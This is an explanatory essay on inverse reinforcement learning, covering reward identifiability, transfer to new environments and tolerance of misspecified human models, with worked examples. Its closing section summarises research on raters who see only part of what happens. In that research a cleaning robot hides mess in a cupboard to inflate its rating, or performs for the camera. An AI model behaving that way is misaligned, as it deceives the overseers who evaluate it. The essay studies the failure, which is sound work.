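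The same trick works for any change in the probabilities. Two different probability distributions over next states both sum to one, so neither is a multiple of the other. There is therefore a set of numbers, one for each next state, whose average is zero under the old probabilities but not under the new ones. Adding a large multiple of these numbers to the reward doesn't change behaviour in the old environment, but can make the action as attractive or unattractive as one likes in the new one.

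Skalse and Abate's theorem covers every behavioural model that S'-redistribution doesn't affect, including all three standard ones. If τ₁ and τ₂ differ in even one state, some rewards that the model cannot distinguish under τ₁ have different optimal policies under τ₂. They also prove the stronger result that, whatever the true reward is, the rewards that the model cannot distinguish from it under τ₁ include pairs whose STARC distance under τ₂ is arbitrarily close to 1, the maximum. By the triangle inequality, at least one reward in such a pair is about 0.5 or more from the true reward.

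Their illustration needs no enormous rewards. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid whose edges wrap around. In training the floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to go right ends up to the right, the upper right or the lower right with equal chance, and the other moves slip in the same way. Let the reward depend on where the agent lands relative to where it was. These two rewards then have the required property:

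| Where the agent lands | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Upper right or lower right | 1 | 2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Upper left or lower left | −1 | −2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both rewards, trying to go left earns −1, and the other two moves earn 0. When the floor dries and the agent always lands where it aims, it is rewarded for going right under the first reward and for going left under the second.

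### What a limit on rewards restores

The customer with M = −100 gets −99 from curry and 101 from stew, yet chooses between the surprise dish and the sandwich as if little were at stake. If all rewards are between −10 and 10, M must be between −9 and 9. The surprise dish is then worth at least 1 − 18d, so it remains better than the sandwich as long as d is below about 0.028.

A limit of this kind gives a general guarantee for noisy demonstrators with a known β. Suppose every reward lies between −B and B and, for each action, the change of environment moves at most a fraction δ of the probability from some next states to others.

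1. Under any one reward, the value of any one policy changes by at most e = 2Bδ/(1 − γ)². At each step, the change alters the expected reward by at most 2Bδ and the expected value of the next state by at most 2Bδ/(1 − γ), and these effects accumulate over the discounted steps.
2. In the old environment, the true and learned rewards give every policy the same value, apart from a constant.
3. We can therefore compare two policies under the true reward in the new environment by going back to the old one, switching to the learned reward and returning. Doing this for both policies takes four changes of environment, so the best policy for the learned reward loses at most 4e.

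With γ = 0.9 and B = 1, the loss is at most 800δ. Returns range from −10 to 10, so this bound is informative only when δ is below 0.025. It is uninformative for the slippery grid, where rewards are at most 2 but drying the floor moves two thirds of the probability.

The guarantee doesn't extend to optimal demonstrators. If an optimal customer always orders the surprise dish, the learner may conclude that the sandwich is worth 0.999 and that M = −1. When the share of curry rises to 51%, the surprise dish is worth 0.98 under the learned reward, so the canteen switches to the sandwich. If the sandwich is really worth 0.5 and M is really 0, the canteen loses 0.5 a day.

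The bound also limits the loss only in absolute terms. If the surprise dish were worth 0.01 on average and the sandwich 0.005, M = −1 would reverse the customer's preference at d = 0.01. The orders are the same for every M, so the limit B has to come from another source. A learner that penalises large rewards will return M = 0, but this is a guess about how the customer feels about curry.

### Changing the discount factor

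With a new discount factor, the trouble comes from potential shaping. Suppose a learned reward differs from the true one by shaping at γ₁, and someone uses it at γ₂. The added term splits into two parts:

γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s')

The part in brackets is ordinary shaping at γ₂, which only subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return. The remainder accumulates along the trajectory and adds

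(γ₁ − γ₂) Σₜ γ₂ᵗ Φ(sₜ₊₁)

This sum depends on which states the agent visits, so it can change the order of policies.

Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can go straight to its destination or stop somewhere on the way. Suppose the direct route earns 1, while the detour earns 0 on its first leg and 2 on its second. At γ₁ = 0.9, the detour is better because it is worth 1.8. Giving the stop a potential of −100 changes the rewards for the two legs to −90 and 102, and the detour is still worth −90 + 0.9 × 102 = 1.8. At γ₂ = 0.89, the detour is worth 1.78 under the original reward but 0.78 under the shaped one, so the direct route is better under the shaped reward.

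They prove that if shaping at γ₁ doesn't change the behaviour a model predicts, the model cannot guarantee the right optimal policies at any other discount factor. The rewards for which it predicts the same behaviour again include pairs at distances up to 1. The only exception is an environment where actions never affect the next state, such as the original single-state canteen, because the agent there never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

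A limit on the potentials helps here too. If no potential exceeds K in absolute value, the extra term is at most |γ₁ − γ₂| K/(1 − γ₂). But in practice γ₁ is uncertain, because it describes the demonstrator's patience. A learner that assumes the wrong γ₁ or τ₁ makes a closely related mistake.

### Narrowing the set of rewards

Skalse and Abate note that some of these counterexamples disappear if we restrict which rewards are possible. If a reward can depend only on the state and the action, no two rewards differ by redistribution. If a reward can be nonzero for only one transition, no two differ by potential shaping. Like limits on the size of rewards, these restrictions help only if the true reward satisfies them.

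The state-action form requires that the reward for an action doesn't depend on how the action turns out. This assumption fails for a customer who likes stew and hates curry, but we can restore it by making each dish a state in which the customer eats on the next step. With γ = 0.9, eating then earns (1 + M)/0.9 in the curry state and (1 − M)/0.9 in the stew state. These rewards depend only on state and action, the surprise dish is still worth 1 for every M, and changing the odds has the same effect as before. The ambiguity that the restriction removed as redistribution is therefore present again as shaping.

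In the state-action form, shaping adds γ E[Φ(S')] − Φ(s), where the expectation depends on the training environment's transition probabilities. In the earlier bus example, the owner pays 3 a period to run a worn engine, 10 to replace a new engine and 12 to replace a worn one. Normalising the reward for keeping an engine to zero gave costs of 7.3 for replacing a new engine and 6.3 for replacing a worn one. If a better lubricant now stops new engines from wearing out, an owner with a worn engine should replace it, because replacement costs 12 once, while keeping it costs 3 every period, a discounted total of 30 at γ = 0.9. Under the normalised reward, however, keeping the engine costs nothing and replacing it costs 6.3, so the optimal choice is to keep it. That choice costs the owner 18 more than replacing the engine. The logarithm of the observed policy, which ranks all policies correctly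 in the training environment, can fail in the same way.

Shaping that depended on the actual next state would have given the right answer here. It would have assigned a reward of 2.7 to keeping a new engine that stays new, and replacing the worn engine would then have been the better choice by exactly 18. But that transition never happened in training, so the data don't determine its reward.

The single-transition form suits a person with one goal, such as reaching a particular exit. A reward recovered under this assumption stays correct if the discount factor changes, but not necessarily if the transition probabilities do. Suppose a surprise dish is equally likely to be curry or stew. One customer gets a reward of 2 if the surprise is curry and 0 from anything else, while another gets 2 only if it is stew. Both rewards have the single-transition form and give the surprise dish an expected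 value of 1. If the kitchen stops serving curry, only the second customer has a reason to order the surprise dish.

*From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) studies the reverse problem of what we can infer about the transition function if we know the optimal actions for every reward. Some pairs of transition functions give the same optimal actions for every reward. If a learned reward has the right optimal policies under one function in such a pair, it also has the right ones under the other, so same-optimum guarantees transfer between them.

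For state-action rewards, two environments can have different transition probabilities and still have the same optimal actions for every reward. Suppose a world has two rooms, and the chance of ending up in the first room rises by five percentage points for every action in both rooms. The value of every action changes by the same amount, so the optimal actions stay the same. Batra characterises all changes that preserve optimal actions in this way. If every transition has positive probability and each state has m actions, these changes account for 1/m of the dimensions in which the transition function can vary locally. When rewards can depend on the next state, any difference in transition probabilities at a state with at least two actions changes the optimal actions for some reward.

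### Predictions that every fitting reward shares

Economists often want to predict how people would respond to a policy that nobody has tried. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues showed that some of these counterfactual predictions are the same for every payoff function that fits the data. An analyst can make those predictions without knowing the true payoffs.

The bus example shows which predictions these are. All three rewards in the table explain the owner's current behaviour equally well. For an owner who starts with a worn engine, the entries give the best plan after each change.

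| Change | True reward | Replacing fixed at 0 | Keeping fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner receives 7.2 for each replacement | Replace whenever worn | Replace whenever worn | Replace whenever worn |
| The reward for replacing shrinks by 60% | Replace whenever worn | Never replace | Never replace |
| New engines stop wearing out | Replace once | Replace once | Never replace |

In the first row, the change adds the same known amount to all three rewards. They still differ only by shaping, and the environment is unchanged, so they must all give the same new plan. Under all three, that plan is better than never replacing the engine by 4.7.

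A 60% discount on replacing a worn engine comes to the same 7.2 under the true reward. But if the analyst has fixed the reward for replacing at zero, the discount is also zero. The third row changes the transition function. The second column happens to give the right answer there, but the analyst has no way of knowing which column to trust.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Rolland and colleagues, argues that one can assess the impact of a tax on financial transactions, its example, only by knowing investors' preferences for trading. By the reasoning above, the analyst can use any reward that fits investors' behavior, even if it isn't the true one, provided that the tax does not change the transition function and the analyst can express the tax in the reward's units. Expressing it in those units is not trivial, because the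 analyst must know how much a unit of money is worth to the investor on the reward's scale.

### Agreement in every environment

A criterion can also be strict enough that the transition function no longer matters. Skalse and Abate define one using probability distributions over trajectories. Two rewards are equivalent if, from every starting state, they rank all such distributions the same way, including those that no policy could produce. Every policy in every environment produces some distribution over trajectories, so equivalent rewards rank all policies the same way under every transition function. The criterion still assumes a fixed discount factor, because the return depends on it.

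Two rewards meet this criterion exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling, as the comparison with lotteries over trajectories showed. Redistribution therefore no longer counts as harmless.

Ranking all policies alike under every transition function is a weaker requirement than the criterion. Skalse and Abate show this with an example in which only one action in one state earns any reward. Under the first reward, the action earns 1 if the agent stays in that state and 0.5 if it moves to one particular other state. The second reward swaps these two numbers, and everything else earns 0 under both.

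In any environment, a policy's value is the discounted number of times it takes this action, multiplied by the action's average reward. That average is the same for all policies. It may differ between the two rewards, but it is either positive under both or zero under both. The two rewards therefore rank all policies alike, whatever the transition function. They still differ on whether it is better to take the action once and stay or to take it once and move, but an agent can't choose its action's outcome in any environment. Skalse and Abate leave open exactly which rewards rank policies alike in every environment.

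They consider it redundant to study such strict criteria because the data they analyse can't meet them. That is true of demonstrations in one environment, but other data support stronger guarantees. If a reward is learned from a Boltzmann-noisy judge with a known β who compares all possible fragments of behaviour, it remains correct however the environment's probabilities change, as long as nothing that was impossible becomes possible.

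### Watching the same person in several environments

Demonstrations from more than one environment can also meet the transfer criterion. Rolland and colleagues credit the first results to Amin and Singh (2016) and a follow-up with Jiang. In their setup, the learner chooses the environments and observes an optimal demonstrator in each. This determines the reward up to an additive constant, once its scale is fixed.

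Letting the learner design the environment can work for the same reason as asking an error-free judge about lotteries. The learner builds an environment where the person must choose between staying in one room for good and taking a gamble between their best and worst rooms, then adjusts the odds after each choice. Each choice halves the range of possible values for the room, so seven choices determine its value to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

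The learner often can't design its environments and has to use the ones available. Cao and colleagues' theorem on two sufficiently different environments covers this case for a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator with state-action rewards. Demonstrations in each environment determine the reward up to shaping, so any error that goes undetected in both must be a shaping term in both.

The two versions of the bus, with engines that wear out and engines that don't, satisfy this condition. Suppose the learned reward is off by shaping with potentials Φ in the first version, and that the same error looks like shaping with potentials Ψ in the second. Then the following must hold:

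- Replacing a new engine leads to a new engine in both versions, so 0.9Φ(new) − Φ(new) = 0.9Ψ(new) − Ψ(new). This gives Φ(new) = Ψ(new).
- Keeping a worn engine leads to a worn engine in both versions, so Φ(worn) = Ψ(worn) in the same way.
- Keeping a new engine leads to a worn one in the first version and a new one in the second, so 0.9Φ(worn) − Φ(new) = 0.9Ψ(new) − Ψ(new). With Ψ(new) = Φ(new), this gives Φ(worn) = Φ(new).

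The potentials are equal, so the error is just a constant. Changing the outcome of one action in one state was enough.

The rank test of Rolland and colleagues does this calculation for any set of two or more environments. It also applies when only the discount factor changes, as with a patient owner and an impatient one who have the same reward. Those two owners are enough unless some quantity that varies between states has the same expected next value whichever action the person takes. With the same exception, a single demonstrator is enough if the reward depends only on the state.

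Many real environments fail that condition because they contain exogenous variables, which the person can't influence, such as the weather for the bus owner or share prices for a small investor. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators can then determine the reward, even up to a constant. If the owner enjoys sunny days, for example, this adds the same amount to the reward for every action on a sunny day, and no action affects how many sunny days there will be. The owner therefore makes the same choices with or without this enjoyment, even in a different climate.

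This failure to recover the reward does not harm transfer. An agent that doesn't know how much the owner enjoys sunshine can still manage the bus perfectly in any climate, as long as it can't affect the weather either. Rolland and colleagues therefore also study a weaker goal than recovery. They ask when every reward that fits two demonstrators is good enough to train an optimal agent in a given third environment. But Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2023 that transfer to arbitrary new transition functions requires recovering the reward up to a constant.

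These theorems on noisy demonstrators all assume that rewards depend only on state and action. If the reward can also depend on the next state, two environments may be too few. Each environment reveals at most one average reward per action, so finding the reward for each of an action's ten possible outcomes requires at least ten environments with different odds. Two are enough for the surprise dish, which is either curry or one other meal. Suppose the dish is worth 1 on average when curry makes up 50% of servings and −1 when it makes up 51%. That one-point increase in curry's share lowers the average by 2, so curry must be worth 200 less than the other meal.

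### How different the environments must be

That calculation divides a difference in value by 0.02, so it multiplies any error in the difference by 50. If the learner's estimate of the difference is off by 0.1, its estimate of M is off by 5. A rank test doesn't reveal this, because it only checks whether two environments are different enough in principle. Rolland and colleagues warn that the rank is very sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities, and they give a separate condition for when the learner has only estimated them.

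In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour treat transferability as a matter of degree, arguing that some error is unavoidable with finite data. They call a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of transition functions if, under each one, the policy that is optimal for the learned reward comes within ε of the best possible value under the true reward. They give conditions on how close to optimal the observed demonstrators must be under the learned reward for it to be ε-transferable.

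In each environment, the changes to the reward that a learner cannot detect form a subspace of the space of all rewards. Adding a constant to the reward is undetectable in every environment, but two sufficiently different environments have no other undetectable changes in common. If the angle between their subspaces is small, however, some changes are nearly undetectable in both, and the learner needs a great deal of data to detect them.

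Demonstrations are expensive, so it matters where the learner collects them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) studies a learner that chooses, in each round, which environment from a fixed list to watch the demonstrator in. A robotics laboratory is in this position because changing an object's weight is cheap compared with paying a skilled operator. The learner knows how noisy the demonstrator is and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action.

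For each environment, the learner calculates how much the demonstrator's behaviour there would change if the reward changed slightly in each direction. Shaping does not affect behaviour, so an environment provides no information about the directions that amount to shaping there. The learner first cycles through all the environments until its estimate of the reward is reliable. It then picks whichever environment is most informative about what the earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

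Villin and colleagues prove that after the warm-up, the worst loss over the environments on the list shrinks roughly as one over the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many dimensions of the reward the environments can together reveal, not on how many environments there are. Adding a hundred redundant environments to the list therefore lengthens the warm-up but doesn't change the rate afterwards.

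For an environment that isn't on the list, the bound has a second term that more demonstrations from the listed environments cannot reduce. This term comes from directions of the reward that matter in the new environment but cannot be detected in any listed one. The result is a milder form of the impossibility theorem, because the bounded weights limit the loss.

The experiments used randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method was given 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments, then tested in 1,000 new ones. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100. The first results column is for a list whose environments all differed from each other to about the same degree, and the second is for a list whose environments differed unevenly.

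| Method | Evenly diverse list | Unevenly diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing environments from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Warm-up, then choosing | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Learning a reward in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying the demonstrator in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

The last two rows show that a reward learned from a single environment did worse in new environments than copying the demonstrator. Learning a reward helped only when the demonstrations came from several environments. This matters for anyone who learns a reward expecting it to transfer better than behaviour.

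Choosing the environments carefully helped considerably when some were more informative than others, but made little difference when all were about equally informative. The version without a warm-up, which the theorem doesn't cover, did slightly better than the version with one, so the warm-up is probably longer than necessary.

In another test, the demonstrator walked through mazes towards one of three goals. Without a warm-up, the learner needed 20 demonstrations to do as well across 100 mazes as a learner that cycled through the mazes did with 100 demonstrations. The first learner often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. If the rest of such a maze is open, the demonstrator moves at random, which shows that all the squares they can reach are worth the same.

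## How the criterion decides which errors about people are tolerated

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the learner's behavioural model is correct, but in practice it never quite is. Skalse and Abate cite measurable differences between human demonstrations and artificial ones generated from the standard models. How much a mismatch matters depends on what the learner has to recover, so the same learner watching the same customer can meet one criterion and fail another.

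### A definition of tolerance

Skalse and Abate set out to describe exactly which mismatches are harmless in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Let f be the behavioural model that the learner assumes, g the rule that people really follow, and P the success criterion. If the true reward is R⋆, the learner sees g(R⋆) and returns some reward R' for which f(R') = g(R⋆). The model f is P-robust to misspecification with g (or "tolerates" g, for short) if four conditions hold:

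1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are P-equivalent.
2. Any behaviour that g produces for some reward, f also produces for some reward.
3. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are P-equivalent.
4. f and g are different.

Condition 1 is the main one, and requires that whatever the learner infers from real people counts as correct. Condition 2 ensures that the learner never sees behaviour its model rules out. For example, a Boltzmann-rational customer orders every dish sometimes, so under that model no reward can explain a customer who never orders the third dish. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat "never" as "very rarely", and for those algorithms condition 2 is probably unnecessary. Condition 3 requires that the learner would also succeed if its model were correct. Condition 4 only restricts the definition to cases where the model is wrong.

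If a learner meets the criterion using a wrong model of human behavior, it would also meet it using the correct model. Suppose people behave the same way under two rewards, R₁ and R₂. The learner with the wrong model then infers the same reward, R₃, in both cases. Since it meets the criterion, R₃ has to be equivalent to both R₁ and R₂, so they are equivalent to each other. All the rewards that fit a person's behavior under the correct model are therefore equivalent, and a learner using that model meets the criterion whichever one it infers.

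In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure how large the error is, replacing "P-equivalent" with "within distance ε" in the definition. A wrong model can then do slightly better than the correct one. Suppose two rewards are 2ε apart and people behave identically under both. A learner with the correct model may return either, so it can be wrong by 2ε, while a learner whose mistaken model leads it to return a reward halfway between them is wrong by at most ε.

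### Succeeding by accident

Condition 3 is harder to justify than the others, because it concerns people who fit the learner's model of human behavior, and by assumption nobody does. Skalse and Abate defend it with an abstract example involving four rewards. A concrete version could be a canteen with two dishes, where the learner only has to identify the better one.

| Advantage of the first dish | What the learner expects | What customers do |
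|---|---|---|
| 2 | Always order the first | Always order the first |
| 0.2 | Order each half the time | Always order the first |
| −0.2 | Order each half the time | Always order the second |
| −2 | Always order the second | Always order the second |

Customers notice small differences between dishes, but the learner assumes they don't. When someone always orders the first dish, the learner infers an advantage of 2. The true advantage may be only 0.2, but the first dish is still better. The learner correctly infers which dish every customer prefers, yet it violates condition 3, because under its model customers would order the same way whether the advantage was 0.2 or −0.2.

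Skalse and Abate call this kind of success spurious, since g has to be designed carefully to avoid the blind spots in f. That is fair in the abstract version, where the arrangement looks arbitrary, but less convincing in the canteen, where customers are just more discerning than the learner assumes. Still, excluding such cases does little harm. Anyone relying on the learner's success would have to know that customers notice small differences, and could then give the learner the correct model, which would also succeed.

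The condition makes negative results harder to interpret. "Not robust" can mean that the learner is wrong about real people, or only that it would be wrong about people who don't exist. Each negative result below therefore needs to be checked to see which meaning applies.

### One learner, two verdicts

Suppose a customer's true reward for three dishes is A = (1, 0.9, 0). On 85% of days they order their favourite, and on the rest they pick one of the three at random. The frequencies are then 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational customer with β = 1 takes logarithms and infers the reward (2.89, 0, 0), up to a constant.

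The learned reward ranks the right dish first, so it succeeds under the same-optimum criterion. It fails under the same-ordering criterion because it ranks the second and third dishes equally. If the first dish runs out, a canteen using this reward may serve the third and lose 0.9 a day. The learned reward's STARC distance from A is 0.46.

Skalse and Abate prove that these verdicts hold in general. Under the same-optimum criterion, the Boltzmann model tolerates exactly those people who take every action with positive probability and whose most frequent actions in each state are the optimal ones. This is because a Boltzmann learner can fit any positive frequencies and always infers that the most frequent actions are the best. The relative frequencies of the suboptimal actions do not matter. For example, if a customer with reward A orders the dishes with frequencies 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35, the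 learner wrongly ranks the third dish above the second but still identifies the best one.

The class is wide, but it excludes people who regularly choose against their own preferences out of habit, such as a customer who would enjoy the first dish more but usually orders the second. It also requires a customer who values two dishes equally, with reward (1, 1, 0), to order them equally often. If the customer's frequencies are instead 0.48, 0.42 and 0.1, the learner concludes that only the first dish is optimal. This error is harmless for a canteen choosing one dish, but the learner still fails the criterion as defined.

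Under the same-ordering criterion, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value of β. An equivalent description of tolerance helps explain why. If f succeeds when it is correct, then it tolerates g exactly when people with any reward R behave as f predicts for some reward equivalent to R. When people behave this way, every reward the learner could infer is equivalent to that one, and so to R. Otherwise, conditions 1 and 2 can't both hold.

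Of the three reward changes that preserve the ranking of all policies, only positive scaling alters a Boltzmann policy, and it has the same effect as changing β. A different β is therefore the only departure from the Boltzmann model that this criterion tolerates.

The value of β can depend on the reward, so customers may choose more carefully when they care more. But a single customer must have the same β in every state. Suppose a customer eats lunch and dinner at the canteen, with two dishes at each meal. The better dish is worth 1 more at lunch and 1.5 more at dinner. The customer chooses carefully at lunch (β = 2) and hurriedly at dinner (β = 1), so they order the better lunch 88% of the time and the better dinner 82% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout infers advantages of 2 and 1.5, and concludes that lunch matters more. With γ = 0.9, starting at lunch, it values good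 lunches with bad dinners at 10.5 and bad lunches with good dinners at 7.1. Under the true reward, these values are 5.3 and 7.1, so the learner ranks the two options in the wrong order.

### Why a perfect match leaves no room for error

A model has room for error only if it reveals more than the criterion asks for. Skalse and Abate prove that if the ambiguity of f is exactly the partition P, then f tolerates no other g at all:

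1. Suppose f tolerates g, and take any true reward R. By condition 2, there is a reward R' with f(R') = g(R).
2. By condition 1, R' is P-equivalent to R.
3. The groups of P are exactly the groups that f can't tell apart, so f(R') = f(R).
4. Therefore g(R) = f(R). This holds for every R, so g and f are the same, which contradicts condition 4.

Conversely, suppose f meets the criterion but distinguishes two rewards that P counts as equivalent. Then f tolerates a person who behaves under each of these rewards as f predicts for the other, and who behaves as f predicts under every other reward. The proof shows that a model that meets the criterion can tolerate errors only if it distinguishes some rewards that P counts as equivalent. At one point, Skalse and Abate's commentary on the lemma mistakenly suggests that less ambiguous models are less robust.

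For a Boltzmann learner, loosening the criterion gradually adds tolerance:

| Success criterion | People whom the learner tolerates |
|---|---|
| Exact equality | Nobody, since it fails even with a correct model |
| Equality up to shaping and redistribution | Nobody |
| Same ranking of all policies | Boltzmann-rational people with a different β |
| Same optimal policies | Anyone who takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often |
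| All rewards count as the same | Anyone who takes every action sometimes |

The second row is the fit-to-data criterion for a Boltzmann learner. A correct model meets this criterion by definition, and the lemma shows that no wrong model does.

The optimality model tolerates no errors about people under either of the two middle criteria. An optimal demonstrator who shows all ties reveals only the set of optimal policies, so the learner gets no information beyond what the same-optimum criterion requires. If a Boltzmann-rational customer with reward A eventually orders all three dishes, for example, a learner that assumes optimal choices concludes that the customer has no preference and returns Z.

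Under the same-ordering criterion, the optimality model violates condition 3 except in the smallest environments. Dropping the condition wouldn't help, because with three dishes the model allows only seven possible observations, one for each non-empty set of favourites, while there are infinitely many rankings of the mixtures. Seven observations can't distinguish all of those rankings, however people actually behave.

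The maximum-causal-entropy model behaves much like the Boltzmann model under the same-ordering criterion, where it tolerates a wrong entropy weight α and no other error. Skalse and Abate found no intuitive description of the errors it tolerates under the same-optimum criterion.

If a learner assumes one of the two noisy models and the person follows the other, the learner can get even the optimal policy wrong. In the two-door example, with γ = 0.9 and α = β = 1, a maximum-causal-entropy person usually went right when the best action behind the left door earned 1.1, although going left was best. A Boltzmann learner that watches this person concludes that the right door is better.

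For the opposite confusion, let the actions behind the left door earn 1 and 0, and let both actions behind the right door earn 1.1. Going right is best, and a Boltzmann-rational person does so 52% of the time. A maximum-causal-entropy learner predicts 61%, so it infers that the left door itself carries a reward, large enough to make going left the better choice. Both learners modeled people as noisy, with the right amount of noise, but were wrong about whether people allow for their own future mistakes.

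### Wrong odds and wrong patience

A learner can also be wrong about the environment in which people act. Suppose it assumes the transition function τ₁, but people act under τ₂, and we judge the learned reward under τ₃. Skalse and Abate prove that if τ₁ and τ₂ differ at all, a model that ignores redistribution, as all three standard ones do, fails the same-optimum criterion for every choice of τ₃. A model that ignores shaping also fails the criterion if the learner assumes the wrong discount factor, as long as actions have some effect on the next state.

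The proof is short given the impossibility results for transfer. Since τ₁ and τ₂ differ, τ₃ can't equal both. If τ₃ differs from τ₂, people's real behaviour doesn't determine what is optimal under τ₃. If τ₃ differs from τ₁, the learner's model doesn't determine what is optimal under τ₃, which violates condition 3.

The proof therefore relies on condition 3 alone when we judge the reward in the real environment. The canteen's surprise dish shows that this affects real people. Suppose the dish is curry 51% of the time, but the learner believes curry and stew are equally likely. For a customer who values curry and stew at 1 and a sandwich at 0.5, the learner may return −99 for curry and 101 for stew. The surprise dish's average learned reward is then 1 at even odds but −1 at the real odds, so a canteen that maximises the learned reward serves the sandwich.

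The canteen can avoid this problem by also planning with the wrong odds, because it then still values the surprise at 1 and serves it. The two mistakes cancel whenever a Boltzmann learner observes a Boltzmann-rational person, because the inferred reward reproduces the person's behaviour under the assumed odds, and the most frequent actions come out as optimal. The mistakes no longer cancel when someone corrects the odds without relearning the reward, or trains an agent by trial and error in the real environment.

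A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can mistake a person's impatience for placing less value on a later reward. Suppose a traveller can earn 1 now or 2 one step later, and has a discount factor (γ) of 0.5. The options tie, so a Boltzmann-rational traveller picks each half the time. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 may infer that the later reward is only 1.11 rather than 2. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity to γ surprising, because researchers usually choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to establish afterwards which value produced a given policy.

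A small error about people doesn't guarantee a small error in the learned reward either. The models are not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5 on the STARC scale, however close τ₁ is to τ₂ or γ₁ is to γ₂. When the ambiguity comes from people's behaviour, two true rewards almost 1 apart can produce identical behaviour. The learner gives the same answer for both, so that answer must be at least about 0.5 from one of them.

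Skalse and Abate prove that, for any criterion that is an equivalence relation, whether an error is tolerated doesn't depend on which of the fitting rewards the algorithm favours, so a preference for simple or small rewards doesn't help. Limits on the size of rewards can help if the true reward also satisfies them, just as they do when the environment changes. Other restrictions may be less effective. Under the same-ordering criterion, a Boltzmann learner tolerates wrong odds on a restricted set of rewards only if, for each of those rewards, the wrong odds change the predicted behaviour just as a different β would.

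### Experiments with wrong models of people

Some earlier work looked at particular mistakes. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied learners that are wrong about which options a person had, and found that the results can be catastrophic. For instance, if the first dish has run out and the learner doesn't know it, a customer with reward A appears to like the second dish best. Viano and colleagues (2021) studied wrong transition functions and proposed an algorithm to handle them better.

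Chan and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with many models of human irrationality from behavioural psychology. According to Skalse and Abate, these experiments confirmed that a wrong model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. Hong and colleagues (2023) also studied how errors in the model affect the inferred reward, but many of their results require strong log-concavity, and they left open whether this condition typically holds. They also assumed that a single reward fits the data best, which the shaping and redistribution results rule out in most realistic cases.

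Chan and colleagues' finding is compatible with the theorems in which tiny errors do great damage, because the theorems consider the worst reward that fits, while an experiment measures the reward that a particular algorithm returns. The theorems rule out a guarantee but don't establish how large the error usually is. Skalse and Abate conclude that guaranteeing accurate inferences in real situations will be very difficult, perhaps prohibitively so. That conclusion is reasonable for anyone who needs a guarantee, but the experiments are a reason to build better models of people when good average performance is enough.

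### People who change their minds

Hyperbolic discounting is an obvious first improvement. A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. Skalse and Abate illustrate the consequences with a gym example in which k = 1. The rewards are −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits afterwards, and 0 for going home.

- Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home.
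- After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

Exponential discounting is the only kind of discounting that never makes a person's preferences reverse as time passes. Someone who doesn't foresee such a reversal buys a membership and never uses it. A learner that assumes exponential discounting will conclude that this person enjoys owning a membership.

One would hope that giving the learner the correct discounting rule solves the problem. It doesn't, as a second reward for the same gym shows:

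| | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, as judged beforehand | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, as judged after buying | −1 | −1 |
| Best plan, as judged beforehand | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

Someone who doesn't foresee changing their mind behaves identically under both rewards, even if they choose with Boltzmann noise, though only the first person wanted to get fit. This couldn't happen with exponential discounting, because the choice after buying would show what the person had wanted beforehand.

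Skalse and Abate show that the same problem affects every kind of non-exponential discounting. Even a correct model therefore fails the same-optimum criterion and, by condition 3, can't tolerate any errors. The criterion also becomes less clear, because the person at the reception desk and the same person in the changing room disagree about which policies are "the" optimal ones. Skalse and Abate introduce three behavioural models for such people because the disagreement can be resolved in several ways. A guarantee for hyperbolic discounters therefore has to state whose judgement it follows.

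### Raters who see only part of what happened

People who compare behaviour can mislead a learner too, even if they are patient, consistent and honest, because they may not see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses learners that assume raters see everything when they really see only part. Suppose a rater judges a cleaning robot through a camera in the hall:

| What the robot does | True return | Rater's estimate |
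|---|---|---|
| Cleans every room quickly | 5 | 3 |
| Cleans, but stops to show each finished room to the camera | 4 | 4 |
| Pushes the mess into a cupboard | 1 | 4.5 |

The rater's comparisons reflect the estimates, so the learner recovers a return function that matches the last column. This function fits the data perfectly, so the learner passes the fit-to-data test. But the learner fails the same-optimum criterion, because a robot that maximises the function fills the cupboard.

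*When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that a policy that is optimal only for the rater's estimates must differ from a truly optimal one in at least one of two ways. In deceptive inflation, the policy raises its estimated return and leads the rater to overestimate its return more, as the robot does with the cupboard. In overjustification, the policy accepts a lower true return so that the rater underestimates it less. If someone locks the cupboard, the robot instead stops to show off each room, which lowers its true return by 1 and removes an underestimate of 2.

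The proof needs only one identity. On average,

estimated return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

If a policy has a higher estimated return than another but a lower true return, it must have more overestimation or less underestimation.

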